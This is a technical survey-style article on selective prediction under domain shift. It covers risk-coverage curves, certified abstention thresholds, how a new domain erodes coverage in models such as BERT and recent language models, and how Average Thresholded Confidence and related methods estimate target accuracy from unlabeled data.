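# Adapting selective prediction to a new target domain with unlabeled data or a small labeling budget

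## Abstention, domain shift and the uses of target data

Selective prediction lets a machine-learning model decline to answer on some inputs. A classifier that reads medical scans can pass the hard ones to a radiologist, and a question-answering system can reply that it does not know. C. K. Chow analysed such a reject option for character recognition in 1957, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks. Selective prediction works less well when the inputs change. Engineers train a model and choose its cut-off for declining on labeled examples from one distribution, the source domain. The model is then used on a different distribution, the target domain, where labels are scarce or missing.

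### Coverage and selective error

A selective predictor consists of a model, a confidence score and a threshold. The score for each input is most often the probability that the model gives to its top answer. The model answers if the score is at or above the threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers. Selective error, which many papers call selective risk, is the error rate among the answered inputs, and selective accuracy is one minus selective error.

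In this example, a model has processed ten inputs and would be right on seven of them. The table sorts the inputs by confidence, and each row gives the result of setting the threshold at that row's score.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Wrong / answered | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 10% | 0/1 | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0/2 | 0% |
| 0.91 | right | 30% | 0/3 | 0% |
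| 0.88 | wrong | 40% | 1/4 | 25% |
| 0.84 | right | 50% | 1/5 | 20% |
| 0.77 | right | 60% | 1/6 | 16.7% |
| 0.70 | right | 70% | 1/7 | 14.3% |
| 0.62 | wrong | 80% | 2/8 | 25% |
| 0.55 | right | 90% | 2/9 | 22.2% |
| 0.51 | wrong | 100% | 3/10 | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. With an error target of 20%, the largest coverage that meets the target is 70%, at a threshold of 0.70. With a target of 10%, it is only 30%, because of the one confident mistake at 0.88. The curve does not have to rise steadily. Here, that mistake raises the error to 25%, and the three correct answers after it lower the error again.

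A selector that abstained on the wrong answers first would do better with the same model, reaching 70% coverage with no errors and 80% coverage with an error of 12.5%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use the general form of this upper bound. If the model's accuracy on all inputs is *a*, the best possible selector has a selective accuracy of 1 up to coverage *a*, and *a*/*c* at any larger coverage *c*.

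How close a score comes to the ceiling depends on how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. In the table, 16 of the 21 such pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), for which lower is better. Averaging the last column gives an AURC of 0.153, compared with 0.065 for the best possible selector. Some papers instead report the area under the accuracy-coverage curve (AUACC), for which higher is better. These measures all describe the whole curve, so none depends on a choice of threshold.

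### Certifying a threshold on labeled data

One error in seven answers gives only a rough estimate of the error rate on future answers. To guarantee an error rate, an engineer needs an upper bound that accounts for sampling error. The standard method starts with a labeled calibration set that the model has not trained on, an error target α and a tolerated failure probability δ.

1. List candidate thresholds from strict to permissive before looking at the calibration labels.
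2. At the strictest one, count the answered examples *n* and the errors *k* among them. Compute the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which is the error rate *U* at which *k* or fewer errors in *n* answers would have probability exactly δ.
3. If *U* is at most α, the threshold passes; go on to the next. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used the exact binomial bound. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced the stopping rule, fixed-sequence testing, to selective classification. The probability of certifying any bad threshold, meaning one whose true error exceeds the target, is at most δ, even though each test runs at the full δ and there may be hundreds of them. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) sketches the proof. The procedure cannot certify any bad threshold without first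 passing the earliest one in the list, and a single test wrongly passes that threshold with probability at most δ.

Geifman and El-Yaniv instead used a binary search over the *m* calibration examples, splitting δ equally among about log₂ *m* tests. This worked well with plenty of labels. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 calibration images, a 1% error target and δ = 0.001, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images at the certified threshold, with an error of 0.92%. Using neither the δ split nor the stopping rule is riskier. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline that takes the most permissive of 100 candidate thresholds whose bound passes, testing each at the full δ of 0.05. It exceeded its 10% error target in 9 to 11% of trials without any domain shift.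 Noise in finite test sets may explain part of the excess over 5%, but the baseline also picks the luckiest of many tests, which the stopping rule prevents.

The number of labels needed is easiest to calculate when the model makes no errors, because the condition *U* ≤ α then reduces to (1 − α)^*n* ≤ δ. For a 10% error target at 90% confidence, 0.9^*n* must be at most 0.1, which takes 22 answered examples. A 5% target takes 45. For the 10% target, one error raises the requirement from 22 to 38 and two errors raise it to 52, so when labels are few, the observed error rate must be far below the target. At 95% confidence, a 10% target takes at least 29 examples even without errors, which is why Salem and colleagues could certify nothing with 25 labels from a new domain.

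These counts refer to answered examples. A very strict threshold answers too few to pass even if every answer is correct, so testing ends immediately if the list of thresholds starts there. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore dropped every threshold that answered fewer than 25 of their calibration images. The bump in the ten-input table shows another problem. A cluster of confident errors can stop the procedure early even though a more permissive threshold would have met the target. The certificate remains valid in that case, but coverage is lower than it could have been.

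### Kinds of shift

The certificate holds only if the calibration examples and the future inputs come from the same distribution. Three kinds of distribution shift matter, and they differ in what stays the same between the two distributions.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given an input stays the same. For example, a model trained on questions about Wikipedia articles may start to receive questions about programming, but the right answer to any given question does not change. Dua, Strubell and colleagues (2022), in *To Adapt or to Annotate*, classify a dataset built from the programming forum Stack Overflow as covariate shift. Even this mild kind of shift can invalidate a guarantee that error stays below a target. Salem and colleagues calibrated a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on equal shares of easy, medium and hard science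 questions, then tested it on a mix that was half hard. The realized error exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials. Source labels remain usable under covariate shift, because their relation to the inputs is unchanged, if each example is weighted by its density ratio, the factor by which its input is more common in the target domain than in the source.

Label shift is the reverse case, in which the proportions of the classes change but the inputs within each class keep their distribution. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses the term in this sense. Suppose that spam rises from 10% to 40% of a mailbox, while spam and ordinary messages each look the same as before. A message that had an even chance of being spam now has an 86% chance, because the odds of spam have grown sixfold. The old classifier's confidence is therefore wrong in a predictable way. Dua and colleagues,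 however, use "label shift" for nearly the opposite case, where the inputs match but the answers given those inputs change.

Under general shift, anything about the data may change. For example, the question "Who is the prime minister of the United Kingdom?" has different right answers in collections of articles from 2020 and 2026, and the mix of questions will have changed as well. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a test on pairs of target distributions that cannot be told apart without labels. In all 180 pairs, the methods that used no target labels gave identical output for both members. Any method that works from unlabeled inputs must therefore assume something about the shift, and in practice it is hard to tell which assumption is safe. Dua and colleagues found it difficult to sort their datasets by type of shift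 even with 100 labeled examples per target domain.

### What a new domain damages

A fall in coverage at a fixed error rate can come from the model's accuracy, the ranking of its scores or the fit of the threshold. If only four of the ten answers in the example were right, even the best selector could answer no more than five inputs at a 20% error target, and adjusting the scores or threshold would not help. If seven answers were still right but the three mistakes had the highest scores, no threshold would meet the target, although accuracy had not changed. If the original answers and their order stayed the same but every score moved halfway towards 1, the old threshold of 0.70 would accept all ten inputs, with an error of 30%, while a new threshold of 0.85 would restore the original 70% coverage.

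Real shifts mix these. Rabanser and Papernot found that the accuracy-coverage curve dropped further below its ceiling both on CIFAR-10 images under growing corruption and on tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data. The ceiling already accounts for the lower accuracy, so the wider gap suggests worse ranking, though the gap can also widen when accuracy falls and AUROC stays the same.

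It is easiest to see how domain shift harms the threshold when the model and its scores stay fixed and only the calibration data changes. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a hard multi-subject exam, and applied it to the science questions of ARC Challenge. The model answered 28.8% of them, compared with 69.5% under a threshold calibrated on ARC itself. The whole difference arose because the MMLU-Pro threshold was too strict. A change of prompt can also make a threshold too lenient. When Qwen3-4B had to reason step by step, its old threshold gave an error of 20.3%, above the 10% target. Recalibration cut the error to 6.7%, but coverage was 36.0%, compared with 86.9% under the original prompt, so the new prompt had also hurt accuracy or ranking.

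A threshold moved between two domains can become too lenient or too cautious, depending on which domain supplied the labels. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, calibrated twelve versions of open language models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to answer only when the chance of being right exceeded 75%. The same rule was then applied to PopQA, whose questions range from famous to obscure subjects. On PopQA the models answered 29% of the questions, and fewer than three quarters of those answers were right. When the rule was calibrated on PopQA instead, it was too cautious on TriviaQA. A shift can also reduce coverage, the share of questions answered, while the old threshold still keeps error steady. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a model given 6 frames of each video instead of 18 kept its error near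 9% at the old threshold, but its coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%.

With two classes, a method that only refits a temperature on target data can correct the abstention threshold but not the ranking of inputs. Temperature scaling, the most common form of recalibration, divides the model's raw outputs (the logits) by a constant *T* before turning them into probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) notes that this does not affect accuracy. In the two-class case, the top probability is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)), where *d* is the gap between the two logits. This probability increases with *d* for every *T*, so the inputs stay in the same order and only the position of a given threshold changes. At *T* = 2, for example, a threshold of 0.80 on the rescaled score accepts the same inputs as a threshold of about 0.94 on the original score. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*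 (2023) states the general principle that a strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves selective performance unchanged.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order of inputs ranked by top probability, because that probability also depends on how the rest is spread across the other classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At *T* = 1 the top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, but at *T* = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input ranks higher. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a 100-class image benchmark, temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap to the ceiling largely unchanged. Averaging several independently trained networks reordered the inputs and narrowed the gap.

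### Coverage at the best threshold and at a threshold fixed in advance

"Coverage at a given error rate" can mean two different quantities. The first is coverage at the best threshold. The researcher scores the test set, looks at the labels and reports the largest coverage that meets the target error rate, as with the 70% in the ten-input table. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) reports this maximum, as does *ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023), which describes its metrics as agnostic to the threshold. The second is coverage at a threshold the researcher chooses before seeing any test labels, reported together with the resulting error. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports this quantity, setting its thresholds on separate validation images and applying them once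 to untouched test images.

Without a shift, the choice makes little difference, given enough data. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds on one half of a test set to reach a chosen abstention rate, and the rate on the other half was off by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. Under a shift, the two quantities can differ greatly. For Llama on ARC, the ranking of the scores was the same whether coverage was 28.8% or 69.5%, and so was any metric computed at the best threshold.

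A paper that reports only coverage at the best threshold shows that a good threshold exists, but not that it can be found without target labels or that the system can be deployed at the stated error rate. The figure is still useful for comparing scores, since it separates accuracy and ranking from the choice of threshold. The best practice is to report both a measure of this kind and the coverage at a threshold that can be chosen in practice. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) does this for molecule identification, reporting the area under the risk-coverage curve and the coverage at a certified threshold, with the error checked on held-out data.

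### What target data can do

Data from the target domain can help to choose a threshold, to choose regions of the input space where the model should always abstain, to retrain the model or its confidence score, or to check the result. Unlabeled inputs can help with the first three, each under some assumption about the shift, and are enough to measure coverage, the fraction of inputs the model answers. Checking the error rate requires labels, so a small labeling budget (the number of target inputs for which someone will pay for a label) has to be divided between checking and the other uses. If a model answers half of its inputs, about 44 randomly drawn inputs must be labeled to get 22 answered examples, which are enough to certify an error rate of at most 10% if none of the answers is wrong. Labels used for retraining cannot also be used for this certificate. Neither can labels obtained by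 active selection, which picks the inputs expected to improve the model most and so does not give a random sample.

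## A SQuAD-trained model on five other question datasets: what is lost without adaptation

In 2020, Kamath and colleagues measured how many questions a model can answer reliably when some of them come from a domain for which the developer has no data, labeled or unlabeled. They trained BERT-base, an early pretrained language model, on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a span of words from the passage. They used five other datasets in the same format as target domains. NewsQA has questions about news articles, TriviaQA and SearchQA pair quiz questions with web snippets, HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, and Natural Questions has real search queries.

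Each test set had 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one target dataset, since users of a deployed system ask a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. Some methods also received 2,000 labeled examples from one of the other four datasets, which represented a domain that the developer could foresee. The main results are averages over all 20 pairings of a target dataset with an extra dataset.

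### Coverage on the mixed test

The baseline confidence score was BERT's top probability. The alternative was the output of a calibrator, a small separate classifier that uses passage length, answer length and BERT's five highest probabilities to predict whether BERT's answer is right. In the table, "gap closed" is the share of the difference between the first and last rows that a score recovers.

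| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Gap closed | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's top probability | 48.2% | 0% | 21.1% | 0% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 20% | 26.7% | 12% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the extra dataset | 56.1% | 29% | 29.4% | 18% |
| Best possible selector | 74.9% | 100% | 66.6% | 100% |

At 80% accuracy, the better calibrator gains 7.8 points of coverage out of a possible 26.7. SQuAD labels alone account for 5.4 points, and the extra dataset adds 2.4. Methods that use target data could try to recover the remaining 19 points, or 37 points at 90% accuracy. The best possible selector uses the same BERT answers, so better ranking alone would recover all of this coverage, although no real score may ever rank that well.

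A developer without target data can close somewhat more than 29% of the gap. Kamath and colleagues also ran BERT 30 times on each question, each time with a different random part of the network switched off, and gave the calibrator the mean and variance of the resulting probabilities. This raised coverage at 80% accuracy to 60.0%, which closes 44% of the gap, but each answer takes 30 times as much computation. Using the extra dataset to train BERT itself was less effective, as the retrained model's top probability gave a coverage of only 51.8%.

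All these figures somewhat understate performance, because an answer counted as right only if it exactly matched a reference answer. With NewsQA as the extra dataset and TriviaQA as the target, the researchers read 100 of the calibrator's most confident errors and found that 62 were valid alternative answers or slightly different spans. With HotpotQA as the target, the number was 34.

### Which questions the system answered

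The calibrator's gain came almost entirely from SQuAD questions. Kamath and colleagues report what share of the answered questions came from each domain, and multiplying these shares by the overall coverage gives a rough coverage for each half of the test. At 80% overall accuracy, the system answered about 59% of the SQuAD questions and 37% of the target questions when it used the top probability to decide which to answer, and about 76% and 36% when it used the calibrator. Accuracy on the answered target questions hardly changed, from 58.0% with the top probability to 59.6% with the calibrator. With either method, someone who asked only target questions would have found more than 40% of the answers wrong, although the system's overall error was 20%.

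The top probability does badly on the mixture because the same value corresponds to different accuracy in the two domains. At a top probability of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the target datasets. A single threshold is therefore too strict for SQuAD and too lenient for the target datasets. The calibrator corrects part of this mismatch. One of its most useful inputs is passage length, which differs greatly between the datasets. Removing it lowered coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%.

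Kamath and colleagues also trained a detector on the same inputs to tell SQuAD questions from others and used its output as the confidence score. Coverage at 80% accuracy was 37.9%, lower than with the top probability alone, because BERT also answers many unfamiliar questions correctly. The calibrator had almost no advantage over the top probability when the test contained only target questions. It mainly helps a system that receives both SQuAD and target questions, and does little to separate right from wrong answers within the new domain.

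### Coverage on a purely new domain

Half of each test was source data, so the loss on a purely new domain is larger than the main results suggest. The ceiling on coverage is the model's accuracy divided by the required accuracy, capped at 100%. BERT correctly answers 81.0% of SQuAD questions and an average of 38.9% of questions in the target datasets, which makes 59.9% on the mixture. With a required accuracy of 80%, the ceiling is 74.9% on the mixture, as in the table above, compared with 100% on SQuAD alone and an average of 48.6% on the target datasets alone.

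The next table gives the same calculation for each target dataset, before and after BERT trained on 2,000 labeled examples from that dataset.

| Target dataset | Accuracy, SQuAD only | Ceiling at 80% accuracy | Accuracy with 2,000 target labels | Ceiling at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.4% | 60.5% | 50.5% | 63.1% |
| HotpotQA | 44.9% | 56.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Natural Questions | 42.8% | 53.5% | 54.9% | 68.6% |
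| NewsQA | 40.5% | 50.6% | 44.0% | 55.0% |
| SearchQA | 18.0% | 22.5% | 59.8% | 74.8% |
| Average | 38.9% | 48.6% | 52.6% | 65.7% |

Real coverage would be far below these ceilings. At the stricter top-probability threshold that gave 90% accuracy on the mixture, the model answered only about 14% of the target questions and got 71% of those right. Reaching 80% accuracy on target questions alone would require an even stricter threshold, so coverage would probably be under 14%. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over five quite different datasets.

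All of these thresholds also depended on the test labels, so a developer with only SQuAD labels would not have found them. BERT exceeds 80% accuracy on SQuAD without abstaining, so the most permissive threshold that meets the accuracy target there accepts every question. Accepting every question would give an error of 40% on the mixture and 61% on target questions alone.

Labels from the target dataset helped most when used to train BERT itself. On the mixed test, the area under the risk-coverage curve, here on a scale of 0 to 100, was 20.5 with the SQuAD-trained model's top probability as the confidence score. It fell to 17.9 when the 2,000 target examples trained the calibrator and to 16.4 when they trained BERT. Training BERT on them also raises the ceiling, which changing the confidence score cannot do. The ceiling rose by 52 points on SearchQA but by less than 3 on TriviaQA.

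### Sources of the gap, and how it grows with the shift

Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that includes the work with Papernot, analyses the distance between a selective classifier and its ceiling at every coverage *c*. The gap at *c* is the selective accuracy of the best possible selector minus that of the real one. For BERT's top probability on the mixed test, a coverage of 48.2% is below the overall accuracy of 59.9%, so the ceiling there is 100% and the gap is 20 points. The thesis bounds the gap by a sum of five terms:

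gap(*c*) ≤ label noise + model error + ranking error + sampling error + residual

Label noise is the chance that even an ideal classifier would be wrong on the answered inputs, and model error is how far the actual classifier falls short of the ideal one on those inputs. Ranking error is the difference between the model's average chance of being right on the fraction *c* of inputs where that chance is highest and its average chance on the inputs that the score selects. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples. The residual covers imperfect training and domain shift.

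The formula helps in choosing a remedy. More labels per example address noise, a larger model model error, and a score that reorders the inputs ranking error. The formula is less useful for explaining a particular loss under shift, because the sum is an upper bound whose terms need not add up to the gap, and because a shift can increase the model and ranking errors as well as the residual. Rabanser and Papernot note that the terms interact.

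In Rabanser and Papernot's shift experiments, the gap widened on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue slides from a new hospital, but they measured only the whole gap. The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C, which has 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. They pooled all 15 kinds at each level, so the result does not separate the effects of each kind. The slides come from Camelyon17, a tumor-detection dataset, and results from a single new hospital cannot show how the gap grows with the size of the shift. They plotted both results as whole curves and gave no figures for the coverage lost at a fixed error rate.

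A wide gap can have causes other than domain shift, so a researcher has to compare it with the same model's gap on source data before attributing it to the new domain. The gap averaged over all coverage levels, or excess area, was 0.109 for BERT's top probability on the mixed test, where accuracy was 59.9%. Rabanser and Papernot found almost the same value, 0.107, for Google's language model Gemma 3 4B on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, with 59.6% accuracy and no deliberate shift. The excess area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

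### Losses in current language models

*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) makes that comparison for models that mark names in financial text. On source data, 34.3% of sentences contained an error, but fewer than 2% did among the 40% with the highest confidence. On moderately different text, the error rate was 58.8% overall and still 15 to 25% at low coverage. On very different text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, so even a perfect selector could answer only about 6% of them at a 20% error target. The confidence scores also ranked these sentences little better than chance. The area under their risk-coverage curve was between 0.92 and 0.95, compared with about 0.95 for a random order and about 0.80 for a perfect one.

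Learned confidence scores can lose much of their ranking ability in a new setting. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) tests a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal signals whether an answer is correct. Researchers trained the probe on one of two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, and tested it on the other, in six combinations of model and direction. Its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the target set. In five of the six cases, the transferred probe did worse than a score that needs no training, the probability of a "yes" when a model judges the answer. The model's numerical precision and the maximum reply length changed along with the problems, so the new domain may not explain the whole loss. BERT's calibrator gained from SQuAD labels alone, but half of its test questions came from SQuAD.

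A recent selector similar to that calibrator also failed on a new dataset at thresholds fixed in advance. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained it to judge the language model Qwen3-14B's answers to TriviaQA questions, given without passages. The system answers when the estimated chance of being right exceeds a threshold τ, set at 0.65 and 0.85. On new TriviaQA questions, the selector answered 30.9% with an error of 14.5%, while the model's own recalibrated confidence answered 20.2% with an error of 23.0%.

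They then applied the selector, without refitting anything, to 500 questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without passages. Their scoring rule gives 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the score is positive only if the share of answers that are right exceeds τ. Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector scored below zero, worse than a system that never answers, so its share of right answers must have been below τ for at least one threshold. It still beat the model's recalibrated confidence on NQ-Open, so the training helped somewhat in the new domain.

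A certified threshold calibrated on a different dataset can leave a model answering no questions at all. Salem and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B answered 84.9% of the ARC science questions with a threshold calibrated on ARC, but none with one calibrated on the harder MMLU-Pro exam. For Gemma-3-4B, the share fell from 29.4% to zero. Both models get more than 56% of MMLU-Pro wrong, and no useful threshold could be certified on it. Calibrating on easier questions instead makes the threshold too lenient. When Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-4B on easy ARC questions and tested it on hard ones, using another model's scores to define difficulty, the error was 23.3% against a target of 10%. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) combines certified abstention with continued adaptation for language models that choose among options, as they do in these multiple-choice exams.

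Target labels did not always restore coverage either. In a transfer from NQ-Open to TriviaQA, Salem and colleagues obtained zero coverage both with source labels and with as many as 500 TriviaQA labels. They attribute this to incompatible score distributions, but a threshold calibrated on TriviaQA alone does not depend on the source scores. The models' poor accuracy or ranking on TriviaQA is a more likely cause, and a new threshold cannot improve either one.

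## Average Thresholded Confidence: setting a threshold from estimated accuracy

Unlabeled target inputs are often easy to collect, and running the model on them shows how its confidence scores have changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses these scores to estimate a model's accuracy in the target domain, with a method called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). Because ATC isn't designed to decide when a model should abstain, turning its accuracy estimate into an abstention threshold takes further steps and assumptions.

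ATC leaves the model unchanged and works in two steps:

1. On labeled source examples that the model has not trained on, find the cut-off *t* for which the share of examples with confidence below *t* equals the model's error rate.
2. Measure the share of target inputs with confidence below *t*. This share is the estimated error rate in the target domain.

For example, if the model is right on 80% of the source examples, *t* is the 20th percentile of source confidence. If *t* is 0.70 and 35% of the target inputs have confidence below it, the estimated target accuracy is 65%.

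### Accuracy of the estimates

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image classifiers and on DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to rate product reviews and detect toxic comments. Most target sets were corrupted, redrawn or newly collected versions of familiar image benchmarks. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. All methods used temperature scaling on source data. ATC scored each input by negative entropy, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few classes.

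| Source data and shift | ATC | Average confidence | Confidence bands | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new photos and sketches | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 3.9 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 6.6 |
| Living-17, animal breeds seen in training | 4.2 | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| Living-17, new breeds | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 |

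ATC failed when the target images showed kinds of animals or objects absent from training, although the other methods did worse. On the object benchmark Nonliving-26, its estimates were off by 18.3 points. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) later found errors of about 12 points on the Camelyon17 tissue slides and on photos from wildlife cameras in new places. They also found that ATC is generally inaccurate for models with low target accuracy, which most need to abstain.

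A single cut-off also works poorly when some classes are rare in the training data, because the model tends to be overconfident when predicting common classes and underconfident when predicting rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore fit a separate cut-off for each predicted class. They tested this on 197 shifts, using unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and skin-lesion images from seven outside collections. ATC's average error fell from 4.38 to 3.50 points, and from 4.45 to 2.93 with temperature scaling. Class-specific fitting was especially useful when the target set contained only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes. There it reduced the error, averaged over the methods they compared, from 27.0 to 21.7 points, though the estimates remained poor.

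### From estimated accuracy to a threshold

ATC matches the number of errors, but the inputs below *t* aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. In the ten-input table in the first section, the model is right on seven inputs, so *t* lies between 0.62 and 0.70, with three inputs below it. Two of those three are errors, but the one at 0.55 is a right answer, and the third error is above *t*, at 0.88. These two mismatches cancel, so the count is correct. Read literally, the method predicts no errors above *t*, but the actual selective error there is 14.3%.

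Suppose an engineer takes *t* literally, as the line between right and wrong answers, and wants an error of at most α. The engineer would accept everything above *t*, then add inputs from just below it until they made up a share α of the answers. If the estimated accuracy is *â*, the resulting coverage is *â*/(1 − α), or 72.2% for an accuracy of 65% and an error target of 10%. This is the coverage of the best possible selector, so the rule treats the confidence score as a perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Even if the accuracy estimate is exact, the real error will be above the target unless every right answer is accepted. For BERT on the mixed question-answering test of Kamath and colleagues, the rule would give a coverage of 74.9% at a required accuracy of 80%, while the largest coverage that met the requirement was 48.2%.

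Using *t* itself as the abstention threshold is not safe either. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a simple two-class setting, where one feature always indicates the right class and another, the cue, sometimes misleads. Only the share of inputs with a misleading cue changes between domains. Suppose *x* is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1, and the classifier outputs *x* + 0.5 when the cue is helpful and *x* − 0.5 when it misleads. The answer is wrong if the output is negative, and confidence grows with the output's distance from zero.

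The classifier is then wrong on 44% of the inputs with a misleading cue, those with *x* below 0.5. ATC places its cut-off *t* at a distance of 0.2 from zero, so half of all errors, those with *x* below 0.3, still score above *t*. If the cue misleads in 10% of source inputs and 50% of target inputs, the overall error rises from 4.4% to 22.2%, exactly as ATC predicts. The error among inputs above *t* also rises, from 2.3% to 14.3%, but the accuracy estimate does not show this.

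One possible fix is to apply the same matching to only the accepted inputs. For an abstention threshold τ, the method takes the source examples with confidence at or above τ and finds a second cut-off such that the share of these examples below it equals their error rate. The estimated selective error is the share of accepted target inputs below this second cut-off. In the two-feature example, with τ equal to *t*, this gives the correct 14.3%, because the shift changes only how many inputs have a misleading cue. Real shifts may be more complex. Garg and colleagues tested only the estimate for whole datasets.

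Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, adapted ATC to set a threshold for conformal prediction rather than selective prediction. A conformal predictor returns a set of classes that should contain the right one at a stated rate, such as 90%. For that rate, their method finds the 10th percentile of top probabilities on the target inputs, then measures the share of source examples below it. If the share is 4%, they recalibrate on source labels with an allowed miss rate of 4% instead of 10%, which makes the sets larger. They also compute a mirrored estimate from the source percentile and use the smaller of the two rates.

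Without recalibration, predictors that output sets of classes, tuned to include the right class for 90% of ImageNet photos, included it for only 38% to 64% of sketches, depending on the type of predictor. For one of the types that had dropped to 38%, recalibration brought the rate almost to 90% across the ImageNet shifts and the animal and object benchmarks. This result does not apply to selective error, because a set can contain the right class even when the model's top answer is wrong.

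### Estimating error among accepted inputs

Average confidence is easier to convert into a threshold. The estimated selective error at a threshold is one minus the mean confidence of the inputs at or above it. In the ten-input table, the seven most confident answers have a mean confidence of 0.861, so the estimated error is 13.9%, and the actual error is 14.3%. The estimate is less accurate at a lower threshold. The nine most confident answers have a mean confidence of 0.80, so an engineer targeting 20% error would accept all nine and get 22.2%.

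This method works if mean confidence equals accuracy among the accepted target inputs. A match over the whole dataset is not enough, because overconfidence on high-confidence inputs can cancel underconfidence on low-confidence ones. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on source data often lose their calibration even under covariate shift. Kamath and colleagues saw this loss of calibration in BERT, whose accuracy at the same top probability was much lower on the target datasets than on SQuAD. Multicalibration, which calibrates a model on many overlapping groups of inputs at once, offers some protection. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a theorem that extends its guarantees to covariate shift.

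Another option is to measure accuracy within confidence bands on source data and weight each band's accuracy by the share of target inputs that fall in it. The invented figures below fit the earlier example, with 80% source accuracy and *t* at 0.70.

| Confidence | Share of source inputs | Source error | Share of target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or higher | 50% | 4% | 35% |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 30% | 20% | 30% |
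| Below 0.70 | 20% | 60% | 35% |

At a threshold of 0.70, the selective error on source data is 10%. On target data, the accepted errors make up 0.35 × 4% + 0.30 × 20% = 7.4% of all inputs. Dividing by the coverage of 65% gives an estimated selective error of 11.4%. An engineer who needs a selective error of at most 10% would have to raise the threshold. At 0.90, the estimated error is 4% and the coverage is 35%.

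The bands method assumes that accuracy within each band is the same in both domains, which BERT's results contradict. It amounts to density-ratio weighting with confidence as the only feature. Garg and colleagues tested a version with ten bands, and it did much worse than ATC on most image datasets.

The example suggests one reason for ATC's advantage. The bands method estimates overall target accuracy at 71.6%, while ATC estimates it at 65%. Each input that moves from the top band to the bottom one adds 0.56 expected errors under the bands method and one full error under ATC, so ATC's accuracy estimate drops further when confidence falls. If the model also makes more errors at each level of confidence, as BERT did, this larger drop partly accounts for them.

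### Agreement between independently trained models

Another method, disagreement-based estimation, trains the same kind of model twice with different random choices and uses the share of target inputs on which the two disagree as the estimated error rate. The calculation can be limited to accepted inputs. The estimate depends on how often the models make the same mistake. If each has an error rate of 20%, they can disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, when they always give the same wrong answers, to 40%, when they are never wrong on the same input. Garg and colleagues found that the estimate was off by 17.9 points on Amazon reviews, compared with 2.4 for average confidence.

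Disagreement between two models gives a lower limit on their average error without any assumption about the shift. If a question has a single right answer and the models answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. A disagreement rate of 38% among accepted inputs therefore means the two models have an average error of at least 19% on those inputs. High disagreement can show that a threshold is too lenient for at least one of the models, but low disagreement cannot show that it is safe.

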